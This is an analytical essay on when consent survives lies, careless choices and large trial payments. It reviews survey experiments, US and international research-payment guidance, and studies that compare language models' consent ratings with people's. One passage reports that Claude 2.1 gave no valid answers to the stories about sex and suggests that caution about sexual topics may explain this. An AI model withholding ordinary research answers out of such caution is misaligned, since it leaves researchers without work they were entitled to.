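Participants still thought the liars had acted wrongly. For example, they rated the wrongness of the married man's behavior at 85.04 out of 100, while rating the woman's consent at 77.17. A nationally representative sample of 231 people also judged that there was consent in five of the stories, including those about the surgery and the brain scan, and their ratings did not differ significantly between stories.

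But neither medical lie concealed a danger. In a variant of the surgery story, the doctor truthfully discloses a 1 in 4,000 risk of infection and lies only about the insurance. Participants rated that patient's consent at about 70 whether or not he became infected. The stories about sexually transmitted disease are closer to Maya's, and the HIV story divided participants roughly in half. When the deceived woman was not infected, the average rating was 53.54, which is not significantly different from the rating when she was. The public may therefore think that a lie about a serious bodily risk damages consent more than a lie about a bill does, or people may be reacting to HIV in particular.

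A second surgery story complicates the claim that most people treat consent obtained by deception as valid. Sophia is about to have an operation on one ankle, and her surgeon offers to remove a bunion from her other foot while she is under anesthesia. She wants this only if her insurer will pay. In the version 52 participants read, the surgeon lied that the insurer would pay, and Sophia agreed. In the version another 49 read, he truthfully told her it would not, and she refused. He removed the bunion in both versions.

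Participants rated her consent at 42.08 after the lie and 7.71 after the refusal. They also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment when he had tricked her into agreeing than when he operated despite her refusal (5.04 against 6.18 on a scale from 1 to 7). So they gave her deceived "yes" some moral weight. But their consent rating after the lie was still below the midpoint, and a majority thought the surgeon lacked authorization in this story. When the researchers described battery as intentional touching without authorization and asked for a juror's vote, 60% found him guilty after the lie, which was not significantly fewer than the 69% who did so after the refusal.

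The surveys show that many people still see consent after a lie, but they do not measure how much the lie reduces perceived consent, because none includes a version in which the person agrees after hearing the truth. Marvin's 66.60 could be a steep drop from 95 or a small one from 70.

### Why a lie seems less serious than a threat

Sommers also compared lies with threats, though only in stories about sex. In a preliminary test, people judged it about equally wrong for a man to lie about being married (92.44 out of 100) and to threaten to spread a woman's embarrassing secret unless she slept with him (90.53). Another 111 participants then each read one of the two stories. They rated the woman's consent at 75.70 after the lie and 31.35 after the threat. On average, then, they judged that she had consented in the first case but not in the second, even though the earlier group had found the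 two acts about equally wrong.

The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the question was whether the woman acted of her own free will, the averages were 84.46 after the lie and 30.29 after the threat. When the question was whether she gave the man permission, they were 81.59 and 56.53. Some readers seem to have understood "permission" as just saying yes, which even a blackmailed person does. A language model might interpret the word the same way.

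Participants' comments help explain why the lie seemed less serious. One wrote of the deceived woman, "Just because Ann had false information, she still had a choice, which she made." Others said that nobody had forced her and that she could have said no. Theorists answer that a choice is of little use to someone who has the wrong facts about what she is choosing. They argue that consent lets a person decide by her own values, and that a liar prevents this without removing any of her options.

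Some participants blamed the victims, thinking that the woman should have made inquiries and that Marvin should have called his insurer. Sommers doubts that this explains the difference, since participants could equally have blamed the blackmailed woman for sharing her secret. Another possibility is that people count consent as valid when the person wholeheartedly wants the act at the time, as the deceived woman does and the blackmailed woman does not.

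Another story also counts against that explanation. A man climbs into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend and pretends to be his brother. She thinks he is her boyfriend, wants to have sex with him, and says yes. Readers rated her consent at 25.92, compared with 45.61 for a woman whose partner lied about having HIV and 78.60 for one whose partner lied about being married, though all three women wanted the sex at the time.

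Whether a lie undermines consent seems to depend on whether it changes what the act is. Sommers tested this with 604 people, each of whom read one version of one story. In the medical story, Brett lets a professor examine him in front of a class because he wants to do something useful. In one version, the professor says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. In the other, he says the class will learn something new, although the students have already covered the material. Readers thought the usefulness of the examination mattered more to Brett than which body part was examined, yet they saw more consent when the professor had lied about its usefulness. Stories about a tattoo and a purchase showed the same pattern.

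The public's judgment therefore resembles the old legal distinction that many scholars reject. It also conflicts with Dougherty's view that each person decides which features matter to her. Brett cares about helping the students, but most readers applied a fixed idea of what someone must know before a medical examination, and treated the body part as more important than the purpose. By that standard, many people might accept Maya's consent as valid even though the recruiter lied about side effects, because she knew she was taking an experimental drug, but the HIV results make this less certain.

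"Essential" is still a vague word for what readers are responding to. If researchers call a lie essential because it seems to void consent, they cannot then use that label to explain why the consent is void. They need a way to identify the essence of an act without asking about consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, tried two tests that cognitive scientists use to study how people mentally divide up actions. One uses the word "by", as in "she turned on the light by flipping the switch". The other asks whether people would describe someone as "basically doing" a certain thing. Only the "by" test predicted judgments of consent. People's sense of how an action is put together seems to guide their views on consent given under deception, but "what the act basically is" may be the wrong summary of it.

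### Eight models and a dishonest salesperson

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel gave language models the purchase story from this last experiment. Steve is close to earning a free trip to Europe with his loyalty points, and buys a $50 toy to get the points he needs. He plans to give the toy away, so he hardly cares what it is. In the essential version, the salesperson tells him he is buying a bicycle, but the package contains a camera. In the material version, Steve gets what he ordered, but the salesperson lied when telling him the purchase would earn points.

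Arbel wrote 202 personas, short descriptions of imaginary people with an age, an income, a religion and a political leaning. He randomly assigned each persona to one of the two lies and asked eight models to answer in character. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Chat, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi K2, Mistral Medium and Qwen 3 Max. Each model answered for each persona in a separate session, so it could not adjust its ratings of one lie to match its ratings of the other. In each session, the model rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed that there was consent and how much the subject of the lie mattered to Steve. Arbel then repeated the procedure without personas, which brought the total to 3,232 judgments.

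The table compares the eight models' average in-character ratings with the human averages Arbel reports. He computed the differences before rounding.

| Rating, 1 to 7 | Essential lie | Material lie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, humans | 3.68 | 4.72 | 1.04 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 | 0.35 |
| Importance to the customer, humans | 5.46 | 6.31 | 0.85 |
| Importance to the customer, models | 5.00 | 6.41 | 1.40 |

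Like the human participants, most of the models rated the material lie as more important to the customer but less damaging to his consent. Seven of the eight models matched the human direction on consent, and seven matched it on importance. The exception on consent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose two averages differed by only a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. It followed the human pattern when it answered without a persona, so its failure seems to depend on the prompt.

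Arbel measures how close a model comes to the human result by treating the two differences as coordinates on a graph and taking the straight-line distance between the model's point and the human one. He gives this distance for individual models. For the pooled averages it works out as

√[(0.35 − 1.04)² + (1.40 − 0.85)²] = √(0.476 + 0.303) ≈ 0.88

A distance of zero would mean that the switch from one lie to the other moved consent and importance ratings exactly as much in models as in people. In the pooled models, the switch moved consent ratings only a third as far as in people, and importance ratings more than one and a half times as far. Distances for individual models ranged from 0.65 for Grok-4-Fast to 2.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pooled distance is smaller than most of these because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

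The calculation also leaves out the largest disagreement, because it uses only the differences between the two lies. The models rated consent far lower than people did after both lies, by 1.60 points after the essential lie and 2.30 after the material one. The average human rating was below the midpoint of 4 after the essential lie and above it after the material lie, while the models' average was close to the bottom of the scale in both cases. The models therefore agree with the public that consent is less valid after the essential lie, but they disagree about whether the customer's consent was valid after the material lie, where they side with most theorists.

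Arbel suggests that developers may have caused the low ratings by training models to be cautious about consent, but he calls this speculative. Another of his studies suggests that models do not rate consent low everywhere. In its scenario, a company tells a customer, both orally and in a flyer, that there is no fee, then charges $2.99 for each payment under a clause in the fine print. Laypeople saw more consent to the fee than legal professionals did. The models' average fell about midway between the two groups and did not differ significantly from the laypeople's.

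Arbel also argues that the models must have absorbed ordinary people's reasoning, because legal doctrine would have taught them that the more important lie does more damage to consent. This is not convincing, because the distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement is also legal doctrine, and it predicts exactly the order that the models gave. They may have learned it from law books. They may even have seen this story in their training data, since Sommers published all of her stories in full in 2020. Using separate sessions cannot prevent that, and Arbel accepts that he cannot completely rule it out. The eight models' answers are also not independent of one another, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

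Even if the result is sound, it comes from a case about a $50 toy in which nobody touches Steve or puts him in danger. People generally apply stricter standards for consent when the stakes are higher, so the result may not hold in more serious cases. The eight models also have newer successors, which may answer differently.

A more basic problem is that the salesperson lies in both of Arbel's versions, so the ratings show how models rank two lies but not whether a lie changes their verdict. A test based on Maya's story could include an honest version, in which the recruiter tells her about the nerve damage and she joins. In the other versions he says nothing about it, denies it, or tells her that the injection contains only vitamins. Her question about lasting side effects and her $3,000 would each have to appear in every version or in none. If a model rated her consent at 2 even after the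 recruiter had told her the truth, a 2 after he had lied would not be evidence that the lie lowered the rating.

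## Careless decisions and the ability to decide

Consent might also fail because of how the person herself decides, even if nobody threatens or lies to her. Suppose the recruiter tells Maya the truth about the nerve damage, threatens nobody, and offers her $60,000 instead of $3,000. She says yes immediately.

She may have answered quickly because she had weighed the risk and decided that the money was worth it. She may have been able to weigh the risk but signed without bothering to. Or the money may have tempted her so strongly that she could not have weighed the risk even if she had tried.

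A person can have decision-making capacity without using it. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers give the example of someone who is able to work out 24 × 7 but just guesses. Philosophers disagree about whether valid consent requires using this capacity or only having it.

| How Maya decides | If consent requires only capacity | If consent requires using it |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs the risk against the money and accepts | Valid | Valid |
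| She could weigh them but signs without thinking | Valid | Invalid |
| The offer leaves her unable to weigh them | Invalid | Invalid |

The worry that $60,000 would impair Maya's judgment is therefore ambiguous. If the offer leaves her unable to weigh the risk, her consent is invalid on both views. If she can weigh it but doesn't, her consent is invalid only on the stricter view, while on the other view she has made an unwise but valid choice.

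### Does valid consent require thought?

According to Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, most philosophical accounts of valid consent set some requirement for the decision itself. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer require it to be rational, while others require it to be well informed or to reflect the person's own values. None of these accounts requires the person to make the best choice, so someone who cares more about money than about her nerves can consent to the trial as long as she has thought about it.

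The case for the stricter view starts from why we care about capacity. We discount a very drunk person's "yes" because she may not understand or want what she is agreeing to. The same may be true of a sober person who agrees without thinking. If the drunk person's "yes" fails for that reason, the sober person's should fail too.

A defender of the weaker view can reply that capacity matters for another reason: it gives a person authority over her own decisions. She keeps that authority even when she decides badly, much as a voter who picks a name at random has still voted. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that responsibility may explain the difference. Maya is responsible for the result if she could have thought about the risk and chose not to, but not if the offer overwhelmed her.

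The stricter view could also invalidate much ordinary consent, since people sign forms every day without reading them. The person receiving the signature usually cannot tell how much thought went into it. But defenders of this view could require careful thought only when the stakes are high, so that a hasty purchase of a toy would be valid while a hasty agreement to a 1 in 200 risk of nerve damage might not be.

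### Marvin, Ellen and Johnny

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers tested which view the public holds. In their first experiment, 364 people each read one story, in which Marvin's doctor offers him elective surgery on a painful ankle, Ellen's date asks her to have sex with him, or two police officers ask to search Johnny's home. Marvin, Ellen and Johnny all say yes.

Every story had three versions. In the first, the character is a capable adult who thinks the choice through carefully. In the second, the character is just as capable but says yes without thinking "even a little bit". In the third, the character cannot weigh pros and cons at all.

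On the 1 to 7 scale, readers rated consent at 5.98 when the character used the capacity to decide, 6.38 when the character had it but did not use it, and 4.78 when the character lacked it. Readers noticed the carelessness but didn't treat a poor decision as a reason to doubt the consent. When asked whether saying yes was probably the right choice, they gave the careful characters 5.05, the careless ones 4.19 and the incapable ones 3.47.

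Surprisingly, the careless characters scored highest. The researchers suspect that readers took the story to imply that carelessness undermines consent, and gave high ratings to show that they disagreed. The difference may not be real, because it disappears when the analysis includes the people who failed an attention check.

The rating for incapable characters, 4.78, is also higher than one might expect. It is still above the midpoint, so lacking capacity lowered the average verdict without reversing it. Jessica's medication did reverse it in the bracelet story. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers point out that the medication gave readers a concrete reason for her condition and affected all of her thinking, whereas the first experiment included no explanation of why Marvin could not weigh a choice. The same problem would arise if readers were simply told that $60,000 had left Maya unable to think,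 since they might not believe that money can do this.

A second experiment specified how Marvin was careless. He agrees to the surgery on impulse, because of peer pressure, without seeking information he could easily get, or because of a superstition. In the story, surgery is wrong for him, and he would have refused it if he had decided properly. Even so, the 384 readers in the main analysis rated his consent at 5.93 when he could have resisted the impulse or pressure but didn't, compared with 6.15 when he decided well, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When he lacked the relevant ability, such as impulse control, the rating was 5.21.

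The table sets these results beside Jessica's. The figures in parentheses include everyone who failed an attention check.

| Experiment | Capacity used | Capacity unused | Capacity lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin, Ellen and Johnny | 5.98 (5.87) | 6.38 (5.91) | 4.78 (4.71) |
| Marvin's four kinds of carelessness | 6.15 (5.67) | 5.93 (5.18) | 5.21 (4.74) |
| Jessica's bracelet | 5.84 (4.60) | 4.80 (4.25) | 2.75 (3.02) |

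Lacking capacity reduced consent ratings in every experiment, with or without the readers who failed the checks. The effect of carelessness was much less stable. In the second experiment it was significant only when those readers were included, and in Jessica's case only when they were excluded.

This matters because the checks removed far more people from some versions than from others. In the second experiment, the researchers dropped 116 of the 211 people who read about a careless Marvin but only 55 of the 212 who read about a careful one. Dropping those 116 would have hidden an effect of carelessness if they had read the story properly and doubted Marvin's consent, but the published averages suggest they had not. The averages imply that the dropped readers rated consent at about 4.2 when Marvin was careful, 4.5 when he was careless and 4.0 when he lacked the ability. People who were not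 paying attention would give ratings like these, close to the midpoint whatever the story said. The main analysis is therefore probably the better guide, and it suggests that carelessness has little effect on perceived consent unless it makes readers doubt the person's capacity, as some did with Jessica.

### Valid consent that someone should not act on

Carelessness had a larger effect on whether readers thought the other party was acting wrongly. They rated the permissibility of Sam's selling the bracelet at 4.14 when Jessica had thought carefully and 2.43 when she had not. That is a drop of 1.7 points, compared with a drop of 1.0 in the consent ratings, and it takes the verdict from just above the midpoint to well below it. In the second experiment with Marvin, carelessness reduced the permissibility of operating by 0.8 points and the validity of his consent by only 0.2. (The appendix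 does not state which way that permissibility scale runs, but the ratings make sense only if higher numbers mean more permissible.)

In the first experiment, however, readers thought it no more wrong to act on a careless "yes" than on a careful one. A likely reason is that the stories left open whether the character had made a bad choice. Surgery might well have been right for Marvin, even if he hadn't thought about it. In the later experiments, readers learned that surgery was wrong for him, or that Sam suspected Jessica would regret the sale. People may object less to acting on a careless decision than to acting on one that is bad for the person who made it.

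Judgments about who owned the bracelet showed the same pattern as the consent ratings. When Jessica had decided carefully, 81% of readers said the bracelet now belonged to the buyer, compared with 57% when she was careless and 21% when she was medicated.

If people judged Maya in the same way, they would say that her hasty "yes" was unwise but valid, though a recruiter who saw that she had not thought about her nerves might be wrong to enroll her. A philosopher who thinks valid consent requires careful thought would say that hers was invalid.

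However, neither experiment with Marvin involved payment. The closest case is his impulse to have surgery, which nobody created, whereas a recruiter who sets the fee at $60,000 so that volunteers will stop thinking about the risk is trying to create an impulse. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers speculate that the quality of a decision may matter more to readers when the person asking for consent seems to be exploiting or coercing someone. The results for Marvin might not apply to Maya.

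Researchers who run trials can often avoid the question. They can ask Maya to explain the risk in her own words, and if she can't discuss anything but the money, they have reason to doubt her capacity to decide. They can also tell her to come back the next day with her answer, which gives her a chance to weigh the risk if she is able to.

### Models from 2023

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the stories about Marvin, Ellen and Johnny to four language models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b. Developers have since replaced all four, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They requested 200 responses from each model and got 199 usable ones from GPT-4, 145 from Llama 2 and 122 from Gemini Pro. Claude gave no valid answers to the stories about sex, so the researchers left it out of the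 analysis.

| Average consent rating | Surgery | Sex | Police search | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.80 | 5.90 | 5.23 | 5.70 |
| GPT-4 | 6.05 | 6.12 | 6.47 | 6.18 |
| Gemini Pro | 4.58 | 3.44 | 4.66 | 4.20 |
| Llama 2 | 2.03 | 2.68 | 1.85 | 2.22 |

The paper attributes the 4.20 to Claude 2.1, which is almost certainly a mistake. Gemini Pro's ratings for the three kinds of story average 4.23, and the paper gives no other overall figure for it. The text reports a correlation of .76 between Claude and Llama 2, but the supplementary table lists the same figure under Gemini Pro and has no entry for Claude. The sample size implied by the statistical tests exactly matches that of the human readers plus the other three models.

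All three remaining models rated consent lower when the character was careless than when they were careful. GPT-4 rated it lower still when the character lacked capacity. Llama 2 and, if one corrects the label, Gemini Pro made no significant distinction between careless and incapable characters. By contrast, carelessness did not lower ordinary people's ratings. Almeida and colleagues go further and say that people think unused capacity makes consent more valid. That claim is too strong, because the difference between careful and careless characters was not significant in their own analysis of the human data (p = .052).

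Almeida and colleagues correlated each model's averages for the nine versions with the human averages. The correlation was .58 for GPT-4, .39 for Llama 2 and .13 for Gemini Pro, and none was statistically significant. With only nine pairs of averages, a correlation has to reach about .67 to be significant, so GPT-4's result does not show that its judgments were unrelated to people's. But GPT-4 matched people much less closely here than in another of their experiments, on when it is acceptable to deceive someone, where its correlation was .96, also with nine averages.

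### Did the models make a mistake?

The models counted carelessness against consent, which conflicts with public opinion but is in the direction favored by philosophical accounts that require careful thought. Some specialists, including DeGrazia and Millum, hold that anyone above the threshold of capacity has the right to decide foolishly, so informed people could defend either answer.

The levels of the ratings are easier to criticize. GPT-4's averages were well above the midpoint even for characters who could not weigh a choice at all, which conflicts with nearly every philosophical account. Almeida and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have given too much weight to the character's explicit "yes". Llama 2's ratings were too low. Taken together, they implied that even able adults who had thought carefully had not given valid consent, a view no one defends.

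Gemini Pro came closest to the stricter philosophical standard. Its ratings for careful characters did not differ significantly from people's, but its ratings for careless and incapable ones were lower. Its ratings also correlated less with people's than any other model's did. However, it gave only 122 answers, about 14 for each version of each story, which is weak evidence that its ratings consistently followed any standard.

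The careless versions of the stories also criticize the character's thinking at length, and that tone may have lowered the models' ratings of everything about the decision. Each model rated ten statements at once, including one about whether the character had decided rationally, and that rating may have influenced its rating of consent.

Caution about sexual topics might explain why Claude gave no valid answers about Ellen and why Gemini Pro rated her consent lowest. Llama 2's ratings were low, but they were highest for sex and lowest for the police search, so such caution cannot explain them. People also rated the police search lowest, perhaps because it is hard to refuse two officers at the door, but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro rated it highest.

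A habit of agreeing or disagreeing with everything cannot explain the extreme ratings either. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that language models tend to answer "no" to moral questions more often than "yes", even when the situation is logically identical. The consent score averages three statements, two of which it reverses. A model that gave the same number *x* to all three would therefore score

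(*x* + (8 − *x*) + (8 − *x*)) / 3 = (16 − *x*) / 3

which is always between 3 and 5. GPT-4's 6.18 and Llama 2's 2.22 are both outside that range. Gemini Pro's 4.20 is inside it, so some of its answers could have come from such a habit.

The models' answers to the three statements agreed with one another less than people's answers did. A standard measure of this agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was .74 for people, .63 for GPT-4, .53 for Gemini Pro and .23 for Llama 2. For GPT-4 it rose to .76 without the statement that the other party had the character's permission. GPT-4 may have treated "permission" as separate from consent, as some of Sommers's readers seemed to when they judged a blackmailed woman. Llama 2's answers agreed so poorly that its average of 2.22 may not measure any single judgment, and reporting the three statements separately would be more informative.

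Almeida and colleagues report average standard deviations in the answers of 13.11 for GPT-4, 10.85 for people, 9.81 for Gemini Pro and 5.28 for Llama 2. These figures are impossible on a scale from 1 to 7, where a standard deviation can hardly exceed 3. They may be totals for the nine versions, in which case the averages would be about 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.6, with GPT-4 varying slightly more than people and Llama 2 about half as much. In most of the paper's other experiments, the models varied less than people, sometimes giving the same answer every time. These comparisons are limited because variation among people reflects real differences of opinion, while variation in a model's answers depends partly on a randomness setting that the researchers chose.

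Later work has tested newer models on related questions. *The Generative Reasonable Person* tested eight of them on lies but did not vary anyone's capacity to decide. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* used GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and were less likely to find defendants guilty. This could be because they judged that there was consent where people did not, or because they required more proof before convicting anyone.

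## Large payments and undue inducement

If Maya's consent is invalid when the recruiter honestly offers her $60,000, it must be because the money impairs her judgment about serious risks. Ethicists call such an offer an undue inducement. US regulators usually use the slightly broader term "undue influence".

### Why an offer is not a threat

The usual starting point is the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles by a US national commission, which is available from the Department of Health and Human Services as *Read the Belmont Report*. It holds that agreement to join a study is valid only if it is free of both coercion and undue influence. It defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally makes to get another to comply. Undue influence works through "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture".

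On these definitions, the offer of $60,000 cannot coerce Maya, because if she refuses, she is no worse off than if the recruiter had never called. The same would be true of $6 million, since a larger sum makes joining more attractive but doesn't make refusing any worse. In 2019, a committee that advises HHS on research with human participants also concluded that a genuine offer of payment cannot coerce someone who has no prior claim to the money.

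A threat to withhold money the company already owes Maya is different. Suppose she has completed half the trial and earned $30,000, and the company refuses to pay her unless she takes an extra dose. She is entitled to the $30,000 whether or not she takes the dose, so "Take the dose and we will pay you" is a threat, even though it sounds like an offer.

The commission did not keep the two categories apart. One of its examples of undue influence is a threat to withdraw health services to which a person is entitled, which is coercion by the commission's own definition. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, classify that example as blackmail. The US Food and Drug Administration repeats the confusion in *Payment and Reimbursement to Research Subjects* (2018), which tells the boards that review trials to check that neither the amount nor the timing of payment is coercive.

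Board members are often confused too. Emily Largent and three colleagues surveyed them and discussed the results in a paper that an NIH presentation lists as "Misconceptions about Coercion and Undue Inducement". Many members thought an offer was coercive if it merely led someone to join a study they would otherwise have declined, a standard that would make almost every job offer coercive.

A language model may have learned the same loose usage. If someone asks it whether $60,000 "coerces" Maya, a "yes" might mean only that she is joining for the money. Asking whether her consent is valid is safer.

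### What the guidance permits

The FDA says paying trial participants is common and generally acceptable. It treats payment as a recruitment incentive and tells review boards not to count it as a benefit of the trial, so a board cannot use high pay to justify approving a trial that is too dangerous.

OHRP, the HHS office that oversees research, takes the same view of what boards should weigh. But it also accepts that a payment may include compensation for risk, and that volunteers may reasonably join for it. OHRP (2013) acknowledged that paying for risk is controversial, partly because it is hard to say how much a risk is worth, but noted that many people would not join a risky study without some payment.

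The 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, are stricter. They say researchers should pay for time and inconvenience, using the local minimum wage as a reference, and should not base the amount on the risk. They also say the payment must not be so large that it persuades people to volunteer against their better judgment or deeply held beliefs.

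Suppose Maya's trial takes 200 hours, including travel, and the minimum wage is $15 an hour. Under the international formula, she would receive $3,000. She would have to spend 4,000 hours in the trial, about two years of full-time work, to earn $60,000 at that rate. Under OHRP's guidance, some of the extra $57,000 could be payment for the risk to her nerves.

The company should expect one case of lasting nerve damage for every 200 volunteers. For each expected case, it pays volunteers a total of $600,000 at $3,000 each, or $12 million at $60,000 each. Someone who cares a great deal about her nerves has a better reason to accept $60,000 than $3,000. If researchers may not pay for risk at all, they can pay no more for a dangerous trial than for a tedious one of the same length.

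Covering expenses is largely uncontroversial. FDA says that reimbursing travel and lodging raises no concern about undue influence. The international standard for running drug trials, ICH's *E6(R3)* (2025), also treats reasonable reimbursement as non-coercive, according to *Summary of Key Changes in the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines*. The committee advising HHS reasons that a volunteer who gets back her train fare has only broken even, so the money gives her no reason to prefer the trial to staying at home. It says much the same about fair pay for her time, except that even modest pay may be an incentive for someone with no other income.

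The timing of a payment matters as well as its size. If the company will pay Maya the whole $60,000 on the last day and her fingers go numb in the second week, she has a strong reason to stay in a trial she wants to leave, even though she may have consented validly at the start. The FDA therefore recommends that participants earn their payment as the study progresses, with at most a small bonus for finishing. The international guidelines forbid researchers from holding back all or most of the money to keep unwilling people in a study.

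The HHS committee is more willing to allow bonuses for finishing if the researchers also cover participants' costs and pay for their time as the study proceeds. It adds that anyone the researchers remove for safety reasons should still get the bonus. Without that rule, Maya could lose $60,000 by telling the researchers about her fingers, which would give her a reason to stay silent.

Large payments can also tempt people to lie to get into a trial. If Maya already had a nerve condition that should have excluded her, she might conceal it, and her risk could be much higher than 1 in 200. This is a good reason to be careful with large payments even if they never impair anyone's judgment. The committee recommends that researchers check eligibility objectively where they can.

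### If the risks are reasonable

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel is probably the best-known critic of the worry about undue inducement. He argues that proper review of a trial's risks leaves the worry with almost nothing to do. The argument depends on what undue inducement is, and the HHS committee sets out a definition much like his, with three conditions:

1. Someone makes an excessive offer of something valuable.
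2. The offer leads the person to judge badly.
3. Her bad judgment leads her to do something harmful that seriously conflicts with her interests or obligations.

A review board must reject a trial with unreasonable risks, however much it pays participants. If joining a trial with reasonable risks is not seriously against anyone's interests, then no approved trial can satisfy the third condition, and no payment for joining one can be an undue inducement, however large.

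This is a strong argument against anyone who would let Maya join for $3,000 but thinks $60,000 makes the same trial too dangerous. The drug is no more likely to damage her nerves if she is paid more. The committee warns boards about this mistake, since people who feel uneasy about a large payment may really be uneasy about the trial. One way to find out is to ask whether they would approve the trial at $3,000, and many people would not.

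But a board judges whether the risks are reasonable for the kind of people who will join, and it cannot examine each volunteer's life. Suppose Maya is a professional violinist. A small chance of nerve damage that is acceptable for most people could be a terrible risk for her. If the payment keeps her from noticing this, all three conditions can hold even though the board did its job.

The argument also addresses harm rather than consent. A trial of a harmless vitamin might pay so much that one volunteer cannot think about anything else. Joining will not hurt her, but she cannot weigh the choice, so it is questionable whether she has given permission. Because the standard for valid consent rises with the stakes, the vitamin's harmlessness makes a defect in her consent less important, but it does not show that there was no defect.

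For a related reason, the committee uses the definition only as a starting point and does not require the third condition. It worries about payments likely to stop people from properly considering and understanding the study, even if joining would do them no harm. It gives the example of two imaginary applicants to the same approved trial. The first has asked about the risks and understands them. They worry her, and she would probably refuse if the pay were lower, but she needs the money and says yes. The second is desperate for money and does not want to hear about the risks.

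The committee thinks the payment influenced both applicants but unduly influenced only the second. This seems right about Maya, the first applicant. If she turned down $3,000 but accepted $60,000 after thinking again, she behaved as people do when an employer raises a salary. Her choice would then depend on the money, but that wouldn't make it a bad choice or someone else's.

The second applicant is harder to classify, because he may be unable to think about the risks or merely unwilling to, like other careless people. The committee does not need to settle this, because its advice is about what researchers owe him. It says that people are free to make snap decisions about jobs and purchases, but that researchers have a special duty to support careful decisions. Researchers could breach that duty even if his consent were valid.

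They can also fulfil it without cutting his pay. The committee suggests going through the whole consent form with him, testing whether he understood it, and asking how he would feel later if he had traded his health for money. If he says he has "no choice", the researchers should give him more support before they accept his agreement. These steps are meant to make someone like the second applicant more like the first.

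### Against her better judgment

The opposing case is older than the committee's advice. In the early 1980s the bioethicist Ruth Macklin and the philosopher Lisa Newton argued about it in print, and Grant and Sugarman describe the dispute. Macklin's side held that an offer can be so attractive that a destitute person cannot resist it, and that accepting it is then almost as involuntary as giving in to a threat. In outline:

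1. A large enough offer to a destitute person is irresistible.
2. Accepting an irresistible offer is not voluntary.
3. Therefore a destitute person who accepts a large enough offer does not consent validly.

Newton's side replied that calling an offer irresistible only means that the person wanted it more than any alternative, and that people freely choose things for that reason every day. On this view, it is paternalistic to refuse poor people an offer that is made to richer ones.

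The two sides use "irresistible" in different senses. If it means only that $60,000 is by far Maya's best option, the first premise is plausible but the second is false, as the case of the appendicitis patient shows. If it means that Maya could not refuse even if she judged that she should, the second premise is plausible, but the first becomes a psychological claim that needs evidence.

The argument also depends less on the size of the payment than on how much the person needs it. If $3,000 would save Maya from eviction, she may find it harder to refuse than a wealthy person would find $60,000. Reducing her payment from $60,000 to $3,000 would leave her facing the same risk for less money, without restoring her freedom to say no.

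Grant and Sugarman accept part of each position. They concede that a very poor person who joins a study for a large sum acts voluntarily, so they reject the comparison with coercion. They think the real danger is "corruption of judgment", in which an offer tempts someone to do what she believes she should not. They do not object to large payments in themselves, and say that paying someone $1,000 to fill in a psychological questionnaire would be foolish but not unethical.

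They name five conditions that, alone or in combination, make an incentive questionable. The table applies them to Maya, who is not the researcher's patient, student or employee in this version.

| Condition | Maya at $3,000 | Maya at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She depends on the researcher | No | No |
| The risk is particularly high | Arguably | Arguably, and to the same degree |
| The research is degrading | No | No |
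| She dislikes the trial so strongly that only a large sum will persuade her | No, since she joins for $3,000 | Only if she would have refused $3,000 |
| She objects to it on principle | No | Only if the story gives her such an objection |

The fourth row shows a problem with the simplest version of the scenario pair. Maya joins for $3,000 in the original story, so if her attitudes are the same in the second, the extra $57,000 has not overcome any reluctance. The higher payment could still have stopped her from thinking, but it did not change what she did. Testing Grant and Sugarman's worry requires a character who would refuse the smaller sum.

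Even then, the fourth condition seems too broad. Plenty of people would not clean sewers or fight fires without good pay, and we don't usually say that their wages corrupt their judgment. Grant and Sugarman themselves mention firefighters as people who reasonably accept incentives to take risks. They distinguish overcoming an aversion from choosing between two cars when you already want a car, but most paid work is somewhere in between. If Maya dislikes the risk and decides that $60,000 makes up for it, she has acted on her judgment.

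The fifth condition is more convincing. The example is an employer who uses large payments to get religious people to work on the sabbath. Such a worker may believe that no amount of money could make this right, so the payment does not address her objection and only makes it harder for her to live by it. Similarly, Maya might have promised her young daughter after a bad accident never to take another avoidable medical risk. If she thinks it would be wrong to break this promise for money, the recruiter who keeps raising his offer is trying to get her to act against her own principles.

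Another of their cases is the Willowbrook State School in New York, where researchers gave hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities. Parents who enrolled a child in the study could get the child into a residential facility that was otherwise hard to get into. The parents had good reason to be reluctant because they cared about their children. In Grant and Sugarman's view, the offer overcame that reluctance by appealing to the same concern.

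These examples are better evidence that the offer is wrong than that the consent is invalid. The worker who takes the money and works on the sabbath has permitted her employer to put her on the schedule, even if he was wrong to tempt her. Grant and Sugarman say they are concerned with the ethics of offering incentives rather than of accepting them. A model that followed their reasoning might judge that the recruiter acted wrongly but that Maya's consent was still valid.

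Grant and Sugarman also offer researchers a rule of thumb. If nobody will join a study without a large payment, people probably have strong objections to it, and the researchers should find out what those are. But Grant and Sugarman think incentives are harmless in most research, so their view is closer to the HHS committee's than the label "opponents of large payments" suggests.

### The prediction about risk

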